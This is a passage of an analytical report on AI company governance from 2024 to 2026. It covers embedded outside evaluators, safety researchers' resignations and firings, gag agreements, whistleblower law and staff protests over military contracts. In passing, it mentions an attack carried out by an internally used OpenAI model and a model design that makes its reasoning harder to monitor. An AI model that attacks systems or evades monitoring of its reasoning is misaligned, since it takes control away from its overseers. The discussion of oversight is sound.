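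The incidents are the best single explanation for Anthropic's decision to embed evaluators. They also contributed to Coxon's resignation; he told Axios that the summer's hacks had made the danger evident. If the same events led Coxon to resign and the chief executive to act, the four days between the two decisions are very weak evidence that one caused the other. Coxon may have made the announcement earlier or bolder, but Anthropic would probably have embedded evaluators without him.

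Staff pressure in general deserves more credit than this one resignation. Nolan reports that the companies paused training partly because of growing concern among employees, which the July letter had expressed. Leaders can dismiss a security incident as a technical fault if nobody inside treats it as a warning, but in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry did.

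### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The published terms differ considerably between evaluators.

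| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, which six staff use on company equipment in Anthropic's offices | Its risk assessments, including its main conclusions | Can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
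| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, some alignment tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | Findings about released models only | Approves Transluce's staff, decides on extra access and can request redactions |

METR's position at Anthropic looks the strongest. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not block METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it could still require redactions. Three weeks later, these turned out to be extensive.

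On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI was speeding up research at the company. It states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research might help them do so. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers could therefore check only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

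The report still prompted new calls to regulate recursive self-improvement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators without the power to stop a company can give legislators a reason to stop it.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work.

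The rule on conversations matters most for checking leaders, because an executive's misconduct may leave no evidence except what colleagues remember, whereas a fault in a model leaves logs for the evaluators to examine. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells one of Apollo's assessors that an executive ignored a failed safety test. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can then publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

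Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn least about the kind of model that carried out the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This may be the most important term in any of the agreements. The committee has been able to delay releases since 2024, but directors who depend on management for information may not know when to do so. Transluce gives them another source, and because of the 2024 reform, Altman is not on the committee that reads the report.

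All of these are still commitments about process. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, because some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. METR itself discloses these ties, and they do not necessarily make its findings wrong, but an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

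Anthropic's payments to its other evaluators raise the same question. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet Constantin reports that it will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is embedding evaluators at Anthropic, at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without the contract, but the managers who run the contract may want to keep it. Anthropic said the money should come from governments or a pooled fund, but that neither kind of funding existed yet.

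The agreements improve on what came before. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of a new model before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. Five months later, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a conclusion because it was embarrassing. Such an arrangement is also harder to end now, because ending it would attract attention.

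A law could turn these promises into a limit on leaders' power by requiring companies to admit evaluators and letting a regulator act on what they find. Amodei asked governments to require this access, and in November he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's record is less encouraging. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose campaign some OpenAI employees funded, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

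### Whether to leave or stay

Critics of resignation argue, as Hirschman did about schools, that the people who would complain most effectively are the first to leave. OpenAI in 2024 fits this argument well. Leike led a team, argued for its computing power, and could object in meetings where executives made decisions. After he left, the team no longer existed. The new safety committee got technical advice from people who had stayed, including John Schulman and Lilian Weng, but both had left by the end of the year.

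Someone who stays at the company can also delay a launch, refuse to approve a test, or persuade the chief executive in private, though outsiders rarely hear about it.

One advantage of resigning publicly is that it can free researchers to speak and give outsiders information they had no other way of getting. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Leike's account of his team's struggle for computing power made OpenAI's 20% promise a public issue, and Altman felt obliged to renew it. Leike probably could not have said the same things publicly while still running the team.

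Coxon's case is an even stronger argument for leaving. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so the company lost little internal criticism, and his post reached more people than any earlier resignation. The post also seems to have made it easier for his colleagues to speak up. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was arguably more informative than anything Coxon wrote, because Hubinger was still leading that work.

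That also shows the weakness of Coxon's advice to colleagues. If Hubinger, Marks and Benton had already resigned over the same worries, nobody that senior would have remained at the company to confirm his account. A warning from outside is more credible when current employees support it, and they can do that only if their employer tolerates it, as Anthropic apparently did. At a company that punished public criticism or bound its staff with non-disparagement agreements, employees might not have publicly supported a colleague who resigned.

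Leaving makes sense, then, when a researcher has little influence inside the company and something specific to tell people outside it, preferably including a demand. Hitzig made a demand but had too little leverage, while Coxon reached an enormous audience without demanding anything. Nobody in these waves of resignations combined a large audience with a proposal for a body that could overrule the chief executive. Researchers who leave also cannot count on an audience like Coxon's. Sharma had warned seven months earlier that the world was in peril, and far fewer people noticed.

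Embedded evaluators have slightly strengthened the case for staying, because employees can now tell an outsider what the documents leave out. Von Arx told NPR that such people "help you find your blind spots". If a worried researcher whom OpenAI has approved to talk freely to Apollo resigned, she would lose that role, and OpenAI would choose her replacement.

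## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the protections that followed

Researchers who resign can warn outsiders about a company only if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money unless they promised not to criticise it. Their silence also affected researchers deciding whether to work there, who rely partly on what former staff say. If everyone who leaves a badly run company has made such a promise, a researcher may join without knowing about its problems.

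### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, aysja (2024) recounted that OpenAI had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms on 17 May 2024 in an article that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

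A California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. OpenAI could also punish critics by excluding them from the share sales it organised for staff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Job moves rarely show how much money researchers would give up for a principle, but Kokotajlo's refusal does, because all he got in return was the right to criticise the company. He was probably an exception, since aysja thought it likely that most departing employees had signed.

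The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained incorporation papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers gave the company sweeping power over the shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated his signature as a sign that he did know. But chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so the signature is better evidence that he was responsible for the provision than that he knew about it.

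Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

Former employees deserve much of the credit for this. OpenAI had used the agreements for about seven years and abandoned them within days of the publicity, which depended on people like Kokotajlo being willing to talk. Fear of losing recruits may also have played a part, since any candidate could now read that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares, but Altman mentioned only his embarrassment. The people OpenAI released can rely on that release, but future employees have only the company's commitment to change its process, and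 it could still write a new clause into its contracts.

That summer, a forum user alleged that Anthropic had also made employees sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not reveal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them in June. When pressed, he did not deny that some had been confidential, but said that anyone who had signed one could now say so (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). At least one former employee confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him. Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, but its first reply had not made clear that some of the agreements had been secret.

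### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* notes that only seven gave their names. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests the company's apology had not reassured them. Kokotajlo signed by name, and Geoffrey Hinton was among the scientists who endorsed the letter.

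The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop many from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

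The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
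4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The word "verifiably" matters in the principle on anonymous reporting because a company that promises not to trace calls to its own hotline may still be able to. A nervous employee would want a system, perhaps run by somebody else, in which the company could not trace the calls. The principle on confidential information was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed. The signatories conceded that where an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it before going public.

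None of these principles would have given anyone the power to stop or remove a chief executive. The signatories wrote that they did not think special corporate governance structures were enough to overcome the companies' incentives. They may therefore have seen little point in asking for a better board, especially after the attempt to remove Altman failed.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first but withdrew its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. The public learned that the companies had skipped a safety step, but the leaders of both companies kept the same powers as before. A warning can lead to limits on leaders' power only if a director, regulator or legislator who hears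 it is able and willing to act.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline and its new board committee on safety. By August it also had a hotline specifically for AI safety. Warren and Trahan asked how staff were using it and how the company followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bars retaliation and tells employees they may report to government agencies.

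Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets a recruit compare employers before she signs a contract. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed its exit agreements. A company with a clean record might never have faced the same pressure, so publishing the policy is only modest evidence that OpenAI treats critics better than its rivals do.

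In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Most companies have done less to meet the letter's principle on criticism. But this is only a process commitment, like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from the same policy in 2026.

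In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's past agreements with staff, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reported that they alleged the agreements were illegal. They objected that staff had needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and had waived their right to the commission's rewards for informants. American securities law already forbids companies to obstruct such reports, so the complaint relied on a protection that the company could not withhold. There is no public sign that the commission penalised OpenAI.

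The complaint did get senators involved. That month, five of them asked Altman, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether OpenAI itself had the strict anti-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels it required of its suppliers. Charles Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote separately on 1 August about the exit agreements and cited the right-to-warn letter's website.

### What legislators granted

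California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting certain dangers or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

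Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53 meaningfully reduced the power of OpenAI's leaders, who can no longer close the company's hotline. The law still does not let anyone overrule them, but directors who receive quarterly reports have less excuse for not knowing what staff are worried about.

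Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover a wider range of dangers than SB 53. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make workers sign these rights away. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. In October 2026 House Democrats were still asking Altman personally to promise not to fire whistleblowers, which suggests that federal law did not yet clearly forbid such firings.

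The table compares these measures with the letter's four principles.

| Measure | Granted by | Freedom from gag agreements | Verifiably anonymous channel | Open criticism | No retaliation for last-resort disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's new exit terms | Company | Mostly; mutual agreements remain | No | Partly; former staff can speak | No |
| OpenAI's hotlines and policy | Company | No | Partly; the company runs them | Partly; inside the company and to officials | No |
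| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Company | Yes, for safety concerns | Partly; internal, for breaches of the policy | Partly; contracts cannot bar public safety concerns | No |
| SB 53 | California | Partly; protects reports to officials and managers | Partly; reaches directors but not outside experts | Partly; excludes the public | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Congress, if passed | Partly; protects reports to officials and managers | No | Partly; excludes the public | No |

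There is fairly good evidence that researchers influenced the legislators. Grassley saw the letter less than a year before he introduced his bill. He had been writing to government agencies about non-disclosure agreements since at least 2017, so he needed little persuading, but the OpenAI staff gave him a reason to apply that interest to AI. In California, Kokotajlo and another signatory, William Saunders, had publicly supported the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its author tried again the following year with SB 53 and made whistleblower protection the core of the bill.

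OpenAI does not seem to have welcomed SB 53 to please its staff. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, whose small nonprofit had worked on the bill, publicly accused the company of intimidation shortly after the governor signed it. OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

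### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper with researchers from across the industry on monitorability, which is how well people can catch dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

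OpenAI said that day that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust their work required. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

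The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest description of the investigation, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In early September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. The team found disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and suspected the three of giving him details of the company's model designs.

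OpenAI had good reasons to worry about its secrets that month. A rival could profit from the design of a leading model, and police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging a room where the company held sensitive discussions. A company that exempts its safety staff from its confidentiality rules also gives every leaker an excuse.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They said they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow the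 policies in place at the time.

Each also gave a reason for their dismissal. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he had checked with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

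Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department had failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Much of the dispute is about what the rules were. Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked a great deal to outsiders. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company treated the same conduct as normal in September and as a reason for dismissal in October. Both could be partly right if written rules forbade something that managers had routinely tolerated. The disappearing messages don't show which side is right, because people use that setting to hide leaks or out of ordinary caution.

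OpenAI has not published the rules it says the three broke or its evidence that they broke them. It may be protecting the secrets it thinks they shared, or preparing for a lawsuit. Either reason would explain its public silence better than its failure to tell Korbak in writing what he had done. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, since her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would have left records, but nobody has published them.

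Before those firings, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### The researchers' demands and the replies

The three recommended that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, and feared that it would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. They recommended that it stop making models harder to monitor for as long as it relied on monitoring for safety. They also wanted it to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

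An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. The company had already promised most of what was recommended, so agreeing committed it to little that was new. Its earlier conduct on monitorability had conflicted with the recommendations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Karl Koch and two co-authors, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable AI. Two days later the company released Astra, which its own technical paper described as harder to monitor. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the order of events.

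OpenAI kept METR among its embedded evaluators in November. Altman had promised this before the firings, so the letter deserves little credit, though it may have made backing out more embarrassing. The November terms also partly met the request for clear rules, but in a way the three might not have liked. They limit whom Apollo's assessors may talk to freely, which gives staff a better idea of what is allowed but less room for the informal exchanges that Korbak and Balesni had defended.

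Twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter about the firings on 29 October, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the executives had replied that tests must move fast for models to ship on time. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, and there is no public sign of an answer. It came from individual members and was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could legally ignore it.

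### What the protections would have covered

The three, whom the lawmakers called "apparent whistleblowers", say they were doing their jobs and kept OpenAI's secrets. None says they disclosed confidential information to warn the public. The 2024 letter would therefore protect them mainly through its principle on open criticism, which would let staff take concerns to an independent expert organisation such as METR.

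That principle has an exception for trade secrets, which covers the information in dispute. The design of a model like Astra is commercially valuable, but it is also safety information if it makes dangerous reasoning harder to spot. An employee who tells an outside expert only that monitoring is getting worse may reveal little, but the expert will want to know why, and a useful answer may reveal the design. The 2024 signatories left companies and staff to work out what counted as appropriate protection for trade secrets, and at OpenAI in 2026 the company made that decision itself.

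SB 53 would probably not have helped the three researchers much. They seem to be employees it covers, but METR and Greenblatt are neither public authorities nor OpenAI managers, so the law does not protect what staff tell them. If Balesni had taken the same worries to the state attorney general, and reasonably believed that they involved a catastrophic risk, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired him for it. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for internal warnings, because OpenAI would then have to prove that it had another sufficient reason. They have said publicly that their concern for safety was the real reason, but have not identified an internal report that led to the firings.

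A legislature could close this gap by letting staff safely report to approved independent evaluators as well. Companies would reasonably ask the evaluators to accept strict confidentiality duties in return. Few prosecutors can understand a technical warning, and this change would give employees a lawful way to take one to somebody who can.

The three were experienced specialists in a field that has few, but that did not protect them either. OpenAI dismissed them together in the middle of a safety crisis, so its leaders evidently thought they could manage without them and withstand any anger among colleagues. Wang warned that more such dismissals would follow unless employees took a stand. There was no publicly reported walkout, and any employee who agreed with her had to decide whether to object while working for a company that had just asked to look through three colleagues' phones.

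## Petitions, unions and internal pressure from researchers who stay

Researchers who keep their jobs can still press for change, and leaders take their complaints more seriously when they fear that some of the researchers might leave. Staff can use a petition to show a chief executive that they are unhappy before anyone has resigned, though the executive still has to guess how many would leave.

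Managers can't learn much from the number of signatures about how many signers would quit, because signing takes a minute and resigning can cost a researcher millions. If 1,000 people signed and one in 50 of them left when the petition failed, the company would lose 20 people. That would hardly affect it if they came from all over a workforce of 200,000, but it could be in trouble if all 20 were training its next model. Anonymous signatures protect people from retaliation, but they weaken the threat of resignations, since managers can't tell whether they are about to lose anyone they need.

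Staff can also put pressure on leaders by refusing particular tasks, funding the company's political opponents or criticising it in public. Curi reports that AI companies let their top researchers post largely as they please on X because such researchers are scarce. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggested that this tolerance has limits.

### Project Maven in 2018

Google's staff won the best-known victory of this kind. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. According to IPS Journal, they also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew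 the contract when it expired in 2019.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so nearly one in twenty signed. Few resigned, but the resignations showed that at least some signatories were serious.

The staff won a policy concession on the contract and a process commitment, in the form of AI principles that ruled out weapons. Google deleted that commitment in 2025. Neither result stopped the Pentagon from continuing the work. Lovely points out that Palantir took it over, and that the Pentagon later used Maven to run Anthropic's AI in classified settings. Google also became less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired 50 employees who had demonstrated against a contract with the Israeli government.

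### Military contracts in 2026

The argument over military work resumed in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI feared that their employers would accept the Pentagon's terms.

In late February they published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to keep refusing those two uses. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, which could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. The letter addressed a weakness of the Maven campaign, in which one company's refusal sent the work to another. If staff at both companies objected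 in public, each company's leaders could see that their rival would also face staff opposition if it signed a deal.

About 200 people signed on the first day. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI, although TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gave almost 1,000 for the two together. Either way, the signatories were a small share of both workforces, perhaps 1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Alphabet. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same two red lines. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance.

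OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, hours after the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. In return it negotiated the right to build in technical guardrails and to have some of its employees oversee safety inside the Pentagon, according to Newser's *Altman*, which summarises a New York Times report.

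Within days, Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes the new language, which neither side had yet formally signed. The new terms bar intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans and also cover personal data the government buys, such as location records from data brokers. The earlier version had mentioned only "private information", which would not have covered such purchases. Altman said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

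Legal researcher Charlie Bullock called this a significant improvement on the surveillance issue but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other experts doubted that OpenAI could enforce it. The word "intentionally" could allow incidental surveillance, and OpenAI would have to find out about a violation before it could object. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned employees. There is no public sign that OpenAI agreed.

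Staff probably deserve some of the credit for the new wording. Altman first admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" in a post to employees, which he later shared publicly. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, had already written on X that he did not think the deal was worth it. But customers were angry too, and enough switched to Claude to send it to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. The Pentagon also had a reason to be flexible, since it had just fallen out with one supplier and needed another.

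Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei says the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. OpenAI then obtained wording on much the same subject. The Pentagon may have softened its position, or OpenAI's wording may be weaker than what Anthropic wanted. Either way, the amendment is only a policy concession.

Google's staff got even less. In April, more than 600 of them asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified work. This demand was much broader than a ban on two uses, presumably because nobody at Google could easily check what the military did with a model in secret. Google then agreed to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI in classified work. Lovely lists similar agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

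The 2018 campaign had advantages this one lacked. A much larger share of the workforce signed the Maven letter, and the government had not yet shown that it would punish a company for refusing. By 2026, six other companies were willing to do the work, so by refusing, Google would have lost the business without denying the Pentagon anything.

Google's researchers should, though, have been in a stronger position than in 2018 in one respect, because Anthropic had taken the stand they wanted and was hiring. Yet there was no publicly reported wave of resignations over the contract, and the DeepMind staff who explained their colleagues' departures to Fortune that year talked about money, morale and Google's place in the AI race.

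Anthropic's own refusal came from its leaders, but Curi reports that its researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Staff may have more influence when they hold leaders to their public positions.

### The DeepMind union

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, the first at a frontier AI company to do so. One worker told The Guardian, which Lovely quotes, that reports of the coming Pentagon deal had been a particular motive. Another said many colleagues felt complicit in Israel's war in Gaza because Google had supplied AI tools to the Israeli military.

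The union took up three demands that other Google employees had already made: that the company promise not to develop technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people", set up an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse, on moral grounds, to work on a project.

Google could probably accept the first of these and keep its Pentagon contract, because the primary purpose of a general model such as Gemini is not to hurt anyone, even if an army uses it to choose targets. The right to refuse would mean a lot to the individuals who used it, but it would stop a project only if so many people refused that nobody capable was left. Neither would limit the leaders' power.

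The ethics body the union is demanding could be a real limit on the power of Google's leaders, depending on its terms. DeepMind's founders obtained an ethics board from Google in 2014, and it reportedly met once. To do better, the union would have to settle who appoints the members, whether they can block a contract, and whether Google's management can dissolve the body when its members object. The demands as reported include none of these terms.

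The organisers say they are considering protests and "research strikes" if Google refuses. In a research strike, staff would keep making minor updates but secretly avoid any work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. The tactic suits research because a manager can't detect a lack of good ideas as easily as an absence from work. Strikers would also keep their pay, at least until they were discovered.

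Secrecy makes withholding work less effective as a way of bargaining, however. Leaders give in to a strike because they know what will make it stop. If Gemini improves slowly for six months, Google's leaders may blame the technology or the team's manager, and hire more people or hand more of the work to AI. The threat helps the union only if Google believes it, and the union can prove it only by revealing who is taking part. Staff who secretly took part would also risk dismissal for breaking their contracts.

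Unlike a petition, a union can win a negotiated agreement. Hollywood's writers and actors used strikes and collective bargaining to obtain rules on how studios may use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. British law can force an employer to recognise a union with enough support, but only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would have to agree voluntarily to negotiate with DeepMind's staff about ethics. Staff in the US would find it harder still, because employers there can use legal challenges to delay recognition for months or years, and only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

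There is no public sign that Google has granted any of the demands or that a research strike has taken place, though a successful strike would be hard to detect.

### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's staff had more success in opposing political donations by one of their own leaders. In 2025, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money directly. The fund expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026, and told The New York Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. The money did not arrive by then, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

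Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity. Many employees saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, and they had some grounds for linking the company to the fund. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting it up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of a sister organisation named OpenAI as one of his project's four funders, and later said the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and the fund denied that the company had ever funded either group.

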